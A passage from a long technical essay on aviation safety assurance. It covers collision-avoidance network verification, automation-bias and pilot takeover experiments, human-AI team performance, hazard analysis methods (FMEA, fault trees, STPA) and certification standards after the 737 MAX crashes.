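Designers had evaluated the networks with 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran batches of the same size, choosing starting positions and speeds at random from the whole operating range. When the aircraft flew at the same height, a batch contained about 17 collisions on average, or one in 88,000 encounters. When they started at different heights and converged, the average was only 0.07 per batch. If collisions occur independently, the chance that a batch contains none is:

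e^(−0.07) ≈ 93 percent

An engineer who ran one such batch would therefore probably conclude there was no problem. The random search also missed the extreme cases. In 150 million simulations at the same height, the other aircraft was flying faster than 927 feet per second in every collision, but the backwards search found a collision in which it was flying at 390.

The designers instead used simulations to estimate how much the system reduces collisions in realistic traffic. They drew encounters from a statistical model of how aircraft fly and included sensor errors. A rare collision between a 68-knot drone and a 652-knot jet hardly affects that estimate, which is reasonable if such pairs almost never meet. The backwards search shows that a collision is possible but not how often it would happen.

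The risk ratio also hides the collisions that a system causes. Suppose that 1,000 encounters would end in a collision without the system. With it, 40 of them still do, and 10 other encounters that would have ended safely now end in a collision:

(40 + 10) ÷ 1,000 = 0.05

A system that caused no collisions and failed to prevent 50 would have the same ratio. Engineers would want to treat the two systems differently, because the 10 collisions the first system caused involve aircraft that were safe until it intervened.

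In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) regard methods that examine a program's internals as better suited to components, and methods that look only at inputs and outputs as often better for whole systems. The ACAS Xu work fits that division. Reluplex analyses the nodes of one network, while the backwards search only runs the networks, so it can handle any network design with few enough inputs. But the backwards search also needs equations for the aircraft's movements, and its results apply only as far as those equations are accurate.

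### Outside the model

Both kinds of analysis leave out much of what happens in real encounters. Jeannin and colleagues assume exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. Their formulas cannot represent the advisory that ACAS X uses when several aircraft are close at once, and the backwards search covers only two aircraft. A manoeuvre that is provably safe against one aircraft could lead into a third. Proofs about the choice of advisory also don't cover situations where a system gives none, as with TCAS at low altitude over Washington.

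The assumption about how pilots respond is the weakest. Its standard values for a first advisory are the same as those in TCAS, a five-second delay followed by acceleration at a quarter of gravity. Few of the pilots recorded near Boston met these values, so a safety proof that uses them would not apply to most of those responses. The delay is a variable in the formulas, so engineers can choose a longer one, but alerts would then come earlier and more often. Even with a longer delay, the proof would not cover a pilot who never follows the advisory, as happened on the Tupolev over Überlingen.

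## Experiments on people as the backup for automation

The safety proofs for ACAS X hold only if pilots respond as the engineers assumed. Boeing made a similar assumption about how crews would respond to MCAS, and Uber counted on an operator to brake when its software did not. Researchers can test such assumptions in a simulator, where they choose when the automation fails and count the people who notice. Most of the experiments on pilots use conventional automation, while newer experiments on decision making use AI that gives advice.

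### The tasks that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process leaves its operator with tasks that people do badly. Designers want to remove the operator because they consider people unreliable, but they still need somebody to do whatever they cannot automate, which is mostly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs.

Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

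Taking over from automation is difficult because skills fade without practice, and handling a fault usually takes more skill than normal running. The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to take over suddenly does not have that time. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators hardly ever intervene.

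Bainbridge drew on earlier studies and on conventional automation, mainly in industrial plants. Later tests suggest she was too pessimistic about some skills. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation, and found their instrument scanning and manual control mostly intact. Casner told Inside Science that well-learned hand-eye skills tend to last, whereas cognitive skill requires a person to stop and think. Pilots' understanding of the automation is less dependable. When Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected actions by aircraft automation, the share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19 to 86 percent. The pilots understood complex automation less well, and experience made no difference.

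### An aid that is usually right

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid with people who did not. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched four gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when a gauge reached its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point.

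Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding to them. In a session of 100 events, it failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction for another 6. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the 6 events that the aid did not announce | 41 percent | 3 percent |
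| Followed the 6 wrong instructions | 65 percent | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83 | 72 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 89 | 84 |

Researchers call this pattern automation bias, the tendency to rely on an aid instead of checking other information. Over the whole session, the students with the aid gave about five more correct responses in 100 than the students without it. According to the published abstract, the students without the aid did better, but that is true only of the events where the aid failed.

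The students relied on the aid although they underestimated its reliability. On average they estimated that it announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more mistakes of both kinds.

Pilots made the same kind of mistake in a related trial, although they have more training than students and more reason to care about the result. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The article does not give the number of pilots.

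### Pilots who have to take over

Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, studied faults that need a quick response. They told pilots of small aircraft that the study concerned routine use of autopilots, then made the autopilot fail in an FAA simulator. In the most dangerous fault, the trim motor ran nose-down, much as MCAS did. At first the autopilot held the nose up with the elevator, which hid the problem.

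Thirteen of the 24 pilots did not recover, and the researchers froze the simulator when the aircraft was about to hit the ground or was flying too fast. The pilots' mean reaction time was 12.2 seconds, and the median was 6.1. Certification practice allowed about four seconds, one to detect a fault and three more before acting. An audible alarm did not help, since seven failures occurred with it and six without it.

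This was close to a worst case, because the real autopilot of that model switches off when the trim runs away. In an earlier round with 29 pilots and milder faults, nearly everyone recovered. Pilots can therefore be a good backup for one fault and a poor one for another in the same cockpit. After the MAX crashes, John McDermid wrote in the University of York's *Accidental autonomy* (2019) that pilots need knowledge and time to take over, and that the system's design determines how much time they have.

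Automation can also hide a slow fault. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, Van Den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) exposed 20 professional pilots to two faults, each once while flying by hand and once while using a conventional autopilot. In one fault, ice gradually made the elevator less effective and the nose tended to rise. With the autopilot flying, eight pilots noticed this only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two when flying by hand. Detection took an average of 78 seconds with the autopilot and 70 seconds by hand, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

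The other fault was a gradual engine failure, which the pilots noticed after about 20 seconds with or without the autopilot. With the autopilot on, most of them saw the reading on the engine's pressure gauge drop. The researchers take this as a sign that the autopilot left the pilots more attention for the instruments, none of which showed the ice.

Surprise makes a takeover harder even when pilots know the procedure. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) trained 20 airline pilots, who had an average of about 7,000 flying hours, to recover from stalls. They then gave the pilots the same stall twice in one session. They announced one stall, and before the other they led the pilots to expect a test of sensory illusions. The pilots followed the recovery procedure significantly less well when the stall surprised them.

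### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by how widely individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

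People with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a *g* of −0.23 and a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. The result depended strongly on the task and on who was better at it:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| People alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI alone beat people | −0.54 |
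| People chose among fixed options | −0.27 |
| People created something, such as a text or image | +0.19, which could be chance |

In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. In one set of experiments, the AI recognised fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy, people with 55 percent, and the two together with 69 percent. With the same design and an equally accurate AI, people identified birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

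In these experiments, giving a person the final say lowered accuracy on tasks the machine did better. This is a problem for designs that use a person as the backup, because engineers often automate those tasks. However, the experiments measured average performance on ordinary tasks, and an overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still prevent a few very serious mistakes.

### The arithmetic of a human backup

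A simple estimate of how many errors get past both the automation and the person is:

uncaught errors = automation error rate × miss rate

Skitka's aid stayed silent about 6 percent of events. An engineer who measured how often people miss such events without an aid would use a miss rate of 3 percent, but people who had the aid missed 41 percent:

Expected: 0.06 × 0.03 = 0.0018, or about 2 in 1,000 events

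Observed: 0.06 × 0.41 = 0.025, or 25 in 1,000 events

The estimate is too low by a factor of nearly 14 because the miss rate depends on the automation. If people check less as the automation improves, they also cancel part of the improvement. Suppose that a system fails once in 100 cases and people miss a tenth of the failures, so that one case in 1,000 goes wrong. Engineers then make the system ten times more reliable, but people now miss half of its failures:

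1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1 in 2,000

The tenfold improvement has only halved the number of uncaught errors. If the automation keeps improving, its gains will eventually outweigh the rising miss rate, which cannot exceed 100 percent, but by then the person will add almost nothing. Skitka's team did not vary the aid's reliability, so their experiment cannot show how fast the miss rate rises as reliability improves. The only hint is that students who believed the aid failed more often made fewer mistakes.

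An outside cause can also raise both rates at once. On Air France 447, ice left the autopilot and the pilots without reliable speed readings at the same moment. Multiplying the average rates does not account for this.

The simple estimate also leaves out the errors that people add by overruling a correct machine. If *p* is the automation's error rate, *m* the share of its errors that the person fails to correct, and *w* the share of its correct answers that the person spoils, then:

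errors of the combination = *p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × *w*

The AI that judged hotel reviews was wrong 27 percent of the time, and the combination 31 percent. If people corrected a third of its errors, they must also have spoiled about 18 percent of its correct answers:

0.27 × 2/3 + 0.73 × 0.18 ≈ 0.31

When automation is very reliable, even rare human interference matters. Suppose the system errs once in 1,000 cases and a person catches 59 percent of its errors, as Skitka's students did when the aid was silent. The person reduces the total number of errors only if they spoil fewer than about one in 1,700 correct decisions. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but a person who sometimes stops a healthy train may be well worth having if they also prevent a collision.

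### Designs that helped

Designers often show an AI's confidence or explain its reasons to help people judge its advice. Neither made a significant difference on average across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed. Those experiments covered many tasks, so a particular display may still be useful.

In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students work alone or in pairs with the same kind of aid. Working in pairs did not reduce mistakes, and neither did telling students to verify the aid's advice or showing the word "Verify" on the screen. Students whose training explained the two typical mistakes followed an average of 2.6 of the 6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many events when the aid gave no alert. Alberdi et al. (2009) similarly warn that training and new procedures do not address all the causes of apparent over-reliance.

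Physical feedback looks more promising. In the icing experiment, the control column moved as the autopilot worked against the ice. Of the 13 pilots who kept their hands on the column, 2 did not notice the problem until the stall, compared with 6 of the other 7. The pilots chose whether to hold the column, so those who did may have been more attentive. Many newer aircraft have controls that do not move with the autopilot.

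Designers can also divide the work so that the AI does only the parts at which it is clearly better. Vaccaro and colleagues found just three experiments that did this. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is unclear whether dividing the work this way helps or hurts.

Another option is to make the machine the backup for the person. The Nairobi clinics did this when they had a language model check clinicians' notes, and the clinicians made fewer errors. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes a similar arrangement in conventional automation, a system on the F-16 fighter that pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground, but only once a human pilot would already have acted. Its designers ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing a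 collision, so the pilot and the computer rarely compete for control. The system is credited with saving 13 pilots. In both cases the person does the main task and stays in practice, which avoids much of the problem that Bainbridge described.

### From the simulator to a rare emergency

Automation fails far more often in laboratory experiments than in real use. Skitka's aid failed 12 times in just over an hour, whereas an airline pilot may never meet a particular fault in a career. Real operators may therefore be less alert than the students. They are also better trained and have much more to lose, so the laboratory figures could be too high or too low. Pilots in a simulator usually expect something to go wrong, and Landman's experiment suggests that this makes them perform better than they would on an ordinary flight.

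Small experiments also cannot establish a low miss rate. If all 20 pilots in a study respond correctly, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level:

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

Researchers would need to test about 300 pilots without a single miss to show that the miss rate is below 1 percent, and to repeat the test for each kind of fault.

There is still a good case for keeping a person in the system. All 24 flights with the runaway trim would probably have ended in disaster without a pilot, and 11 pilots recovered. *Beyond Automation Surprises* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2005), a simulator study of disturbances on highly automated flight decks, found that pilots generally completed the flight successfully, although poor feedback made them slower to notice problems. People can also deal with faults that nobody foresaw. The night before the Lion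 Air crash, a Lion Air crew stopped a system they had never heard of. Experiments probably understate this ability, because researchers have to invent each fault in advance.

The size of the benefit from a human backup matters when engineers rely on it in a safety assessment. The pilots who faced the runaway trim roughly halved the number of disasters. In aviation, the permitted frequency of a failure falls by a factor of 100 with each higher grade of severity, so a crew would have to catch 99 of every 100 failures to justify moving a hazard down one grade.

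## Hazard analysis methods and how well they find design flaws

Since pilots and other operators miss some failures, engineers try to remove flaws from a design before the system goes into use. To find them, they use hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could reach a hazardous state. Two long-established methods, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis, start from a failure or other unwanted event. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson based on her accident model STAMP, starts from the commands that control the system.

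### Starting from a fault

Analysts using FMEA go through the parts one at a time, write down how each could fail, and work out what the failure would do to the whole system. Suppose that the level crossing has a sensor, a motor that lowers the barrier, and a weight that pulls the barrier down if the motor stops. The analysis might look like this:

| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
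|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Misses a train | The road stays open | 5 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Motor | Stops | The weight lowers the barrier | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weight | Jams | None while the motor works | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, score each quality from 1 to 5 and multiply the three:

risk priority number = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

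Engineers deal with the highest scores first, but the ranking can mislead them. When Sulaman and colleagues analysed a car's automatic braking, they gave the lowest score, 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, to an attacker posing as a sensor. The score was low because they judged the attack very unlikely, although it could make the whole system unsafe.

FMEA considers one cause at a time, so it deals poorly with a motor and a weight that fail together. A fault tree covers such combinations. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. Analysts start with the event they want to prevent and work down to the faults that could produce it:

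train arrives while the road is open = sensor misses the train OR (motor stops AND weight jams)

Suppose that the sensor misses one train in 100,000, the motor stops once in 10,000 closings, the weight jams once in 1,000, and these faults are independent. The probability for each train is then:

1/100,000 + 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1 in 99,000

Almost all of the danger comes from the sensor, so a second sensor would help far more than a better motor. The same methods can expose some serious design flaws. Indonesia's investigators believed these methods would have revealed how much the 737 MAX depended on one sensor.

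Neither analysis includes the trains that run at 200 kilometres an hour. The sensor detects those trains and the motor lowers the barrier, so an analyst who asks how each part could fail has no reason to think about the timetable. An analyst could add "train arrives before the barrier is down" as another branch of the fault tree, but the method does not prompt this, and there is no failure rate to enter. Some engineers extend FMEA to software by counting incorrect behaviour as a failure, but they still need some idea of which behaviour would be incorrect.

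### The four steps of STPA

Suppose engineers are designing an anti-stall function that works much as MCAS originally did. It tilts the tail to push the nose down when a single sensor reports too high an angle of attack, and it can act again five seconds after the pilots use their trim switches.

The engineers begin by listing losses and hazards. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) defines a loss as damage to something stakeholders value. Here the losses are deaths, injuries and the destruction of the aircraft. One hazard is that the tail is tilted so far that the pilots cannot hold the nose up with the control column. Another is that the aircraft is close to a stall. The engineers turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "the tail must never tilt further than the column can counter".

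They then draw the control structure, which includes everyone and everything that gives commands, and the feedback that each receives.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft maker | Manuals and training requirements | Reports from airlines |
| Pilots | Column, trim switches, power cutout | Force on the column, trim wheel, instruments |
| Trim function | Movements of the tail | One sensor's reading, use of the trim switches |

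Some gaps are already visible. The function has no measurement of how far its earlier movements have tilted the tail, and the pilots have no indication that the function is moving it.

Next, the engineers look for unsafe control actions by checking each command against Leveson's four kinds of unsafe control.

| Type | Unsafe action by the trim function | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Command missing | It does not push the nose down as the aircraft approaches a stall | Close to a stall |
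| Command given | It pushes the nose down when the angle of attack is normal | Tail tilted too far |
| Wrong time or order | It acts again before the pilots have reversed the last movement | Tail tilted too far |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It keeps moving the tail past the point that the column can counter | Tail tilted too far |

The engineers do the same for the pilots' commands. For example, it is unsafe for the pilots to cut power to the trim motor before they have moved the tail back.

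Finally, they write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. They consider false or missing feedback, a wrong belief about the aircraft, a bad rule, and a command that has no effect. The program meets its specification in all of these scenarios:

| Scenario | Does any other part break its specification? | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor sticks at a high reading | Yes, the sensor | Compare two sensors |
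| The aircraft flies slightly sideways, so the air meets the sensor at a steeper angle than it meets the wing | No | Compare sensors on both sides |
| The function treats any use of the trim switches as a full correction and acts again at full strength | No | Limit the total movement |
| The pilots have never heard of the function and mistake its movements for those of another system | No | Train the pilots and show when it is active |
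| The designers expect pilots to stop an unwanted movement by pulling the column, but the function must work while they are pulling | No | Let a hard pull override the function |

The last scenario matches the 737 MAX, where pulling the column did not stop MCAS. Satcom Guru's specialist blog post *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019) quotes JATR's finding that pilots therefore also had to use the trim switches within the same three seconds. The post argues that this should have led Boeing to raise the hazard's grade from "major" to "hazardous".

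When the controller is human, engineers need to consider what that person might reasonably believe. Thomas (2020) gives the example of an airliner that hit a sea wall. The unsafe action was raising the nose at low speed, possibly because the pilot believed the engines were already increasing thrust.

### Analysis after the accident

An analysis made after an accident is weak evidence of how well a method finds flaws. Anyone who has read about Lion Air 610 could fill in the tables above without STPA. Engineers on a real project would have a much longer list of scenarios and would not know which of them would cause a fatal accident.

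*Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, a 2024 MIT thesis by Lopes Rose that Leveson supervised, has the same problem. Lopes Rose first analysed the causes of the two MAX crashes and found four weaknesses in the industry's guidance for safety assessment, including poor treatment of human behaviour and of accidents that happen without a failure. Lopes Rose then applied STPA to the same aircraft systems and concluded that it could address these weaknesses. The thesis explains well how STPA could have helped, but because Lopes Rose already knew the causes of the crashes, it can't show whether Boeing's engineers would have found them with STPA in 2012.

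A study of a fertiliser plant came closer to a fair test of STPA against HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a method common in the chemical industry. Leveson describes it in her 2026 paper as the most scientific comparison of the two. HAZOP teams look for ways a process could deviate from its design, such as "no flow" in a pipe. Before the plant opened, an experienced team used HAZOP on its system for removing carbon dioxide and produced 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The team had not identified that a valve supplying seal gas needed to close when another part of the plant tripped.

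Kamran Jamal and colleagues then had a separate team apply STPA to the system, using only information available before the plant opened. Leveson says the team knew nothing about the fire. It identified the fire's causes and the corrections the plant had needed, with less than half the people and less than half the time of the HAZOP team. It also found hazards that the HAZOP team had not adequately considered, such as an automatic shutdown that could coincide with an operator's command to open a valve.

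This result is impressive, but the choice of plant favoured STPA. The researchers knew that HAZOP had missed something important there, so HAZOP could at best have matched STPA. A balanced test would also include plants that had an accident after engineers had analysed them with STPA. The STPA team could ask questions about the plant, and if the people answering knew about the fire, their answers might have contained hints, even though they were limited to documents from before the fire.

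### Comparisons on the same system

Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a system that warns a driver of a collision and then brakes automatically. One researcher had already applied STPA to the system in an earlier study. Another, who had long experience in industry and had not read the earlier results, applied FMEA to the same documents. The STPA analyst found 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst found 21, for a total of 30 distinct hazards.

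According to the paper's text, the two analysts found 13 hazards in common. In its detailed list, those 13 FMEA hazards match only 11 STPA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards each cover two FMEA hazards. The STPA analyst alone found 11 more hazards, and the FMEA analyst alone found 8 more. The numbers below are calculated from the paper's percentages, and a hazard can belong to more than one kind.

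| Kind of hazard | Only STPA | Only FMEA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction between components | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Software | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Component failure | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| System | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figures only slightly support the claim that STPA is better at finding interactions, and they do not support the claim that FMEA cannot find software hazards. Sulaman and colleagues found no major difference in the types of hazard, but STPA gave more detailed causes, such as delayed signals. Neither analyst found a hazard involving human error, which the researchers attribute to the driver's small role in this system. Drivers' behaviour nevertheless contributed heavily to the two crashes with hands-free Fords.

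The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many hazards both analysts missed. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Counting the merged hazards once, the FMEA analyst found 19, and the STPA analyst found 11 of those, or 58 percent. If the STPA analyst also found 58 percent of all the hazards, the total would be:

22 × 19 ÷ 11 = 38

About 8 hazards would then be missing from both lists. The true number is probably higher, because this estimate assumes all hazards are equally easy to find, but obvious ones tend to appear on both lists.

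A comparison with only one analyst per method can't separate the effect of the method from the analyst's skill. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, reduced this problem by randomly dividing 21 students into three groups. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, each on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or TCAS). The students had to write safety requirements for the software.

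| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported | 44 percent | 33 percent | 23 percent |
| Share of the types of requirement | 70 percent | 63 percent | 40 percent |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

The differences in the share of requirements and the extra time for STPA were both statistically significant. Per minute of work, students using STPA reported only about 10 percent more requirements than those using FMEA.

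The shares in the first row add up to 100 percent. If Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had counted each requirement only once, the shares should add up to more than that, unless no two groups reported the same requirement. The shares therefore seem to measure how long each list was. They also did not measure how many of the requirements were wrong or unnecessary. Each group handed in one joint list for each task, so there are only three results for each method, all from people with a few hours of training.

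Other published comparisons favour STPA more strongly. In one that Sulaman and colleagues mention, STPA analysts studied a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans and identified 19 safety requirements missing from two official documents. In another, on a Japanese cargo spacecraft, analysts using STPA found every cause in the existing fault trees and some additional ones. But Sulaman and colleagues point out that the people who made the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA had presented STPA or helped to develop it. Those people may have been better at using STPA, or more inclined to count its extra findings as important.

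### Systems with learned components

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three systems that use machine learning, in medicine and creative work. One was a linear regression model, under development in the Netherlands, to predict sepsis in premature babies. Another used reinforcement learning, and the third used a text-to-image generator. The researchers concluded that STPA's four steps apply to such systems with only a few adaptations.

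People often disagree about what counts as harm from AI, whereas everyone agrees that an aircraft should not crash. Rismani and colleagues therefore allow any kind of harm, including psychological harm, to count as a loss. They also warn that separate checks on data and models can miss the effect of combining them, for example when developers use a harmful dataset to train a classifier that meets a fairness rule. They turned their experience into PHASE, a guideline for people without training in system safety, and four people tried an early draft.

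Their research questions were how to carry out the steps on AI systems and what an analyst gains from doing so, not whether STPA reveals more hazards than another method. Jatho and colleagues' two analyses, of prescription monitoring and face recognition, are more direct evidence that STPA can reveal hazards in the organisations around a learned component, but they do not show how many of these hazards a different method would have found.

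Analysts can do much of STPA without looking inside a model. For a system that predicts sepsis, they could list dangerous mistakes such as "the model gives no alert while a baby is developing sepsis" or "the alert comes after the doctor has started treatment". They could then look for causes outside the model, such as late laboratory results or nurses who have learned to ignore frequent alerts. If the model is a large neural network, it is harder to explain why the model itself gave no alert. STPA is therefore better at identifying which of a network's mistakes would be dangerous than at predicting when they will happen.

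### The case for STPA despite the weak evidence

No study has measured whether STPA prevents accidents, and it would be difficult to do. Suppose that one project in 100 has a serious accident because of a design flaw, and that a better method would halve this rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, researchers would need this many projects for each method:

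7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 4,700

Researchers compare hazard analysis methods by counting the hazards each one finds, but a longer list is not necessarily more useful. A more practical test would be to give several teams a mix of designs, some with real flaws unknown to the teams and others that have worked well for years, and compare how many flaws each method finds and how many false alarms it produces.

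Leveson accepts that very few scientific comparisons of STPA with HAZOP exist and that engineers need more. She argues that the published ones tend to be unfair to STPA because the HAZOP teams are usually experts, the STPA teams are often beginners, and the systems are often very simple. The objection is reasonable, but an advocate of STPA could use it to dismiss any poor result unless the researchers decide in advance who counts as a competent analyst. Beginners were not always at a disadvantage, since the students in the experiment reported more requirements with STPA than with the other methods.

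Her stronger argument is that engineers can start STPA with only a concept, whereas traditional methods need a fairly detailed design. By the time a design is complete, changing a requirement is so expensive that people are under pressure not to find serious problems. A method that finds fewer flaws could therefore be more valuable if it finds them early. The comparisons above could not test this, because the analysts all worked from existing designs.

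Leveson also wants companies to monitor the assumptions that an analysis depends on. At the Moerdijk plant, checking for changes in the catalyst could have shown managers that the old safety tests no longer applied. Engineers at the level crossing could record that the design assumes trains no faster than 100 kilometres an hour, and require the timetable office to consult them before scheduling faster trains. This would help whichever method they had used to find the assumption.

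STPA's lack of probabilities is a harder criticism to answer. A wrong requirement has no meaningful failure rate, but a company with hundreds of scenarios and a limited budget still has to decide which to deal with first. Sulaman and colleagues note that STPA has no step for ranking hazards. FMEA does, although its scores are rough judgements.

It is also unclear whether STPA saves money or time. Leveson says that comparisons in other industries found STPA cheaper than standard methods, particularly once people had experience with it, but the students took 23 percent longer with STPA than with FMEA. Beginners can get stuck on the loss scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure to help them and to reveal gaps in their work.

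Engineers can combine methods. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that FMEA and STPA complemented each other, since each analyst had missed hazards that the other found. In the American nuclear industry, the Nuclear Energy Institute's guidance document NEI 20-07 combines STPA with probabilistic risk assessment to address systematic failures in important safety systems. For the trim function, engineers could use a fault tree to estimate the chance that a sensor sticks, and STPA to find that the pilots have no way of knowing what is moving the tail.

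## What certification asks of the component and the aircraft

Regulators will not certify an airliner without a safety assessment, so its maker has to analyse hazards. Engineers divide the work between two levels. For the aircraft and its systems, SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes ARP4754 on development and ARP4761 on safety assessment. For the software inside those systems, the standard is DO-178C. Regulators accept these standards as a way to comply with the law, though the standards are not laws themselves.

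### From the aircraft down to the code

Analysts using ARP4761 list the aircraft's functions, work out what would happen if each one stopped or acted at the wrong moment, and grade the severity from minor to catastrophic. Engineers following ARP4754 then design systems to carry out the functions, and give each part requirements and a level of rigour based on the grades. The software team has to show that the program meets its written requirements and does nothing else that matters. Afterwards, the analysts check that the finished parts together keep each dangerous condition within its permitted frequency.

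Reverse thrust in flight can destroy an aircraft, so analysts would grade its unwanted use as catastrophic. In Daniel Jackson's simplified account of the A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw, the software had to block reverse thrust unless the wheels were turning. A software team could check such a program at level A, the strictest level, and find nothing wrong.

The whole argument for safety has two steps:

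program → specification (no reverse thrust unless the wheels turn)

specification + facts about the world → requirement (reverse thrust on the ground and never in the air)

DO-178C addresses whether a program meets its specification. The mistake at Warsaw was in an assumption about the world, because a wheel can slide on water without turning. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, traces this reasoning to a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who argued that a specification satisfies a requirement only in combination with knowledge of the world. A checker can therefore be right that a program meets its specification while the aircraft is still unsafe.

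Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers can in principle check a program perfectly against its specification, but nobody can be equally sure of the assumptions about the world. Stating those assumptions is often the hardest and most fault-prone part of the project.

DO-178C also requires programmers to report to the safety analysts any requirement they have to add themselves, such as a limit on how long to trust an old sensor reading. Reporting it can expose a flaw in the system if someone recognises how the choice could affect the aircraft.

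### How a wrong grade spreads

*Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?* (2021), by Paul Hampton and Dewi Daniels, the second of whom helped write DO-178C, traces the effects of Boeing's decision to grade a fault in MCAS as "major". A single device can usually meet the failure limit for that grade, and the software needed only level C. Even if the FAA had not delegated much of its oversight to Boeing, it would not have joined the software audits of a level C project by an established supplier.

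Boeing had some evidence that the grade was wrong. In a 2012 simulator session, one test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic.

A higher software level would not have corrected the design. Level A has nine more objectives than level C and much more independent checking, but a level A program would still have followed one sensor if that was in its requirements. If the failure had been graded catastrophic, Boeing could not have relied on one sensor and would have had to change the system before anyone wrote the code.

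### What changed after the 737 MAX

The US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, and several of its provisions concern the people who check aircraft. According to Hampton and Daniels, the law ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture and ended FAA staff bonuses that depended on manufacturers' schedules. It also created civil penalties for supervisors who interfere with employees acting on the FAA's behalf, and gave the agency money for more technical staff.

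The law also requires makers of airliners to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the pilots, including how it can fail. It directed the FAA to write new rules requiring companies that modify an existing airliner to assess how each significant change affects the whole aircraft, using realistic times for the pilots' response. Both provisions are closely relevant to the MAX, since some FAA specialists may not have known about the larger limit on MCAS and Boeing had relied on pilots responding within three seconds.

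Revising an assumption about pilots can expose hazards elsewhere. When the FAA asked Boeing to re-examine other critical systems with new assumptions about pilots' response times, Boeing found two bundles of wiring for the tail that were close enough together to risk a short circuit.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* rule took effect in September 2024, although advisers had proposed much of it long before the crashes. It applies one set of criteria across the aircraft's systems, including flight controls and engines, and it is stricter about latent failures, which stay hidden until something else goes wrong. Suppose that a hidden fault and a second failure would together cause a catastrophe. Previously, a maker could have met the limit of one in a billion with an average such as this:

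hidden fault on 1 flight in 1,000,000 × second failure once in 1,000 hours = 1 in a billion

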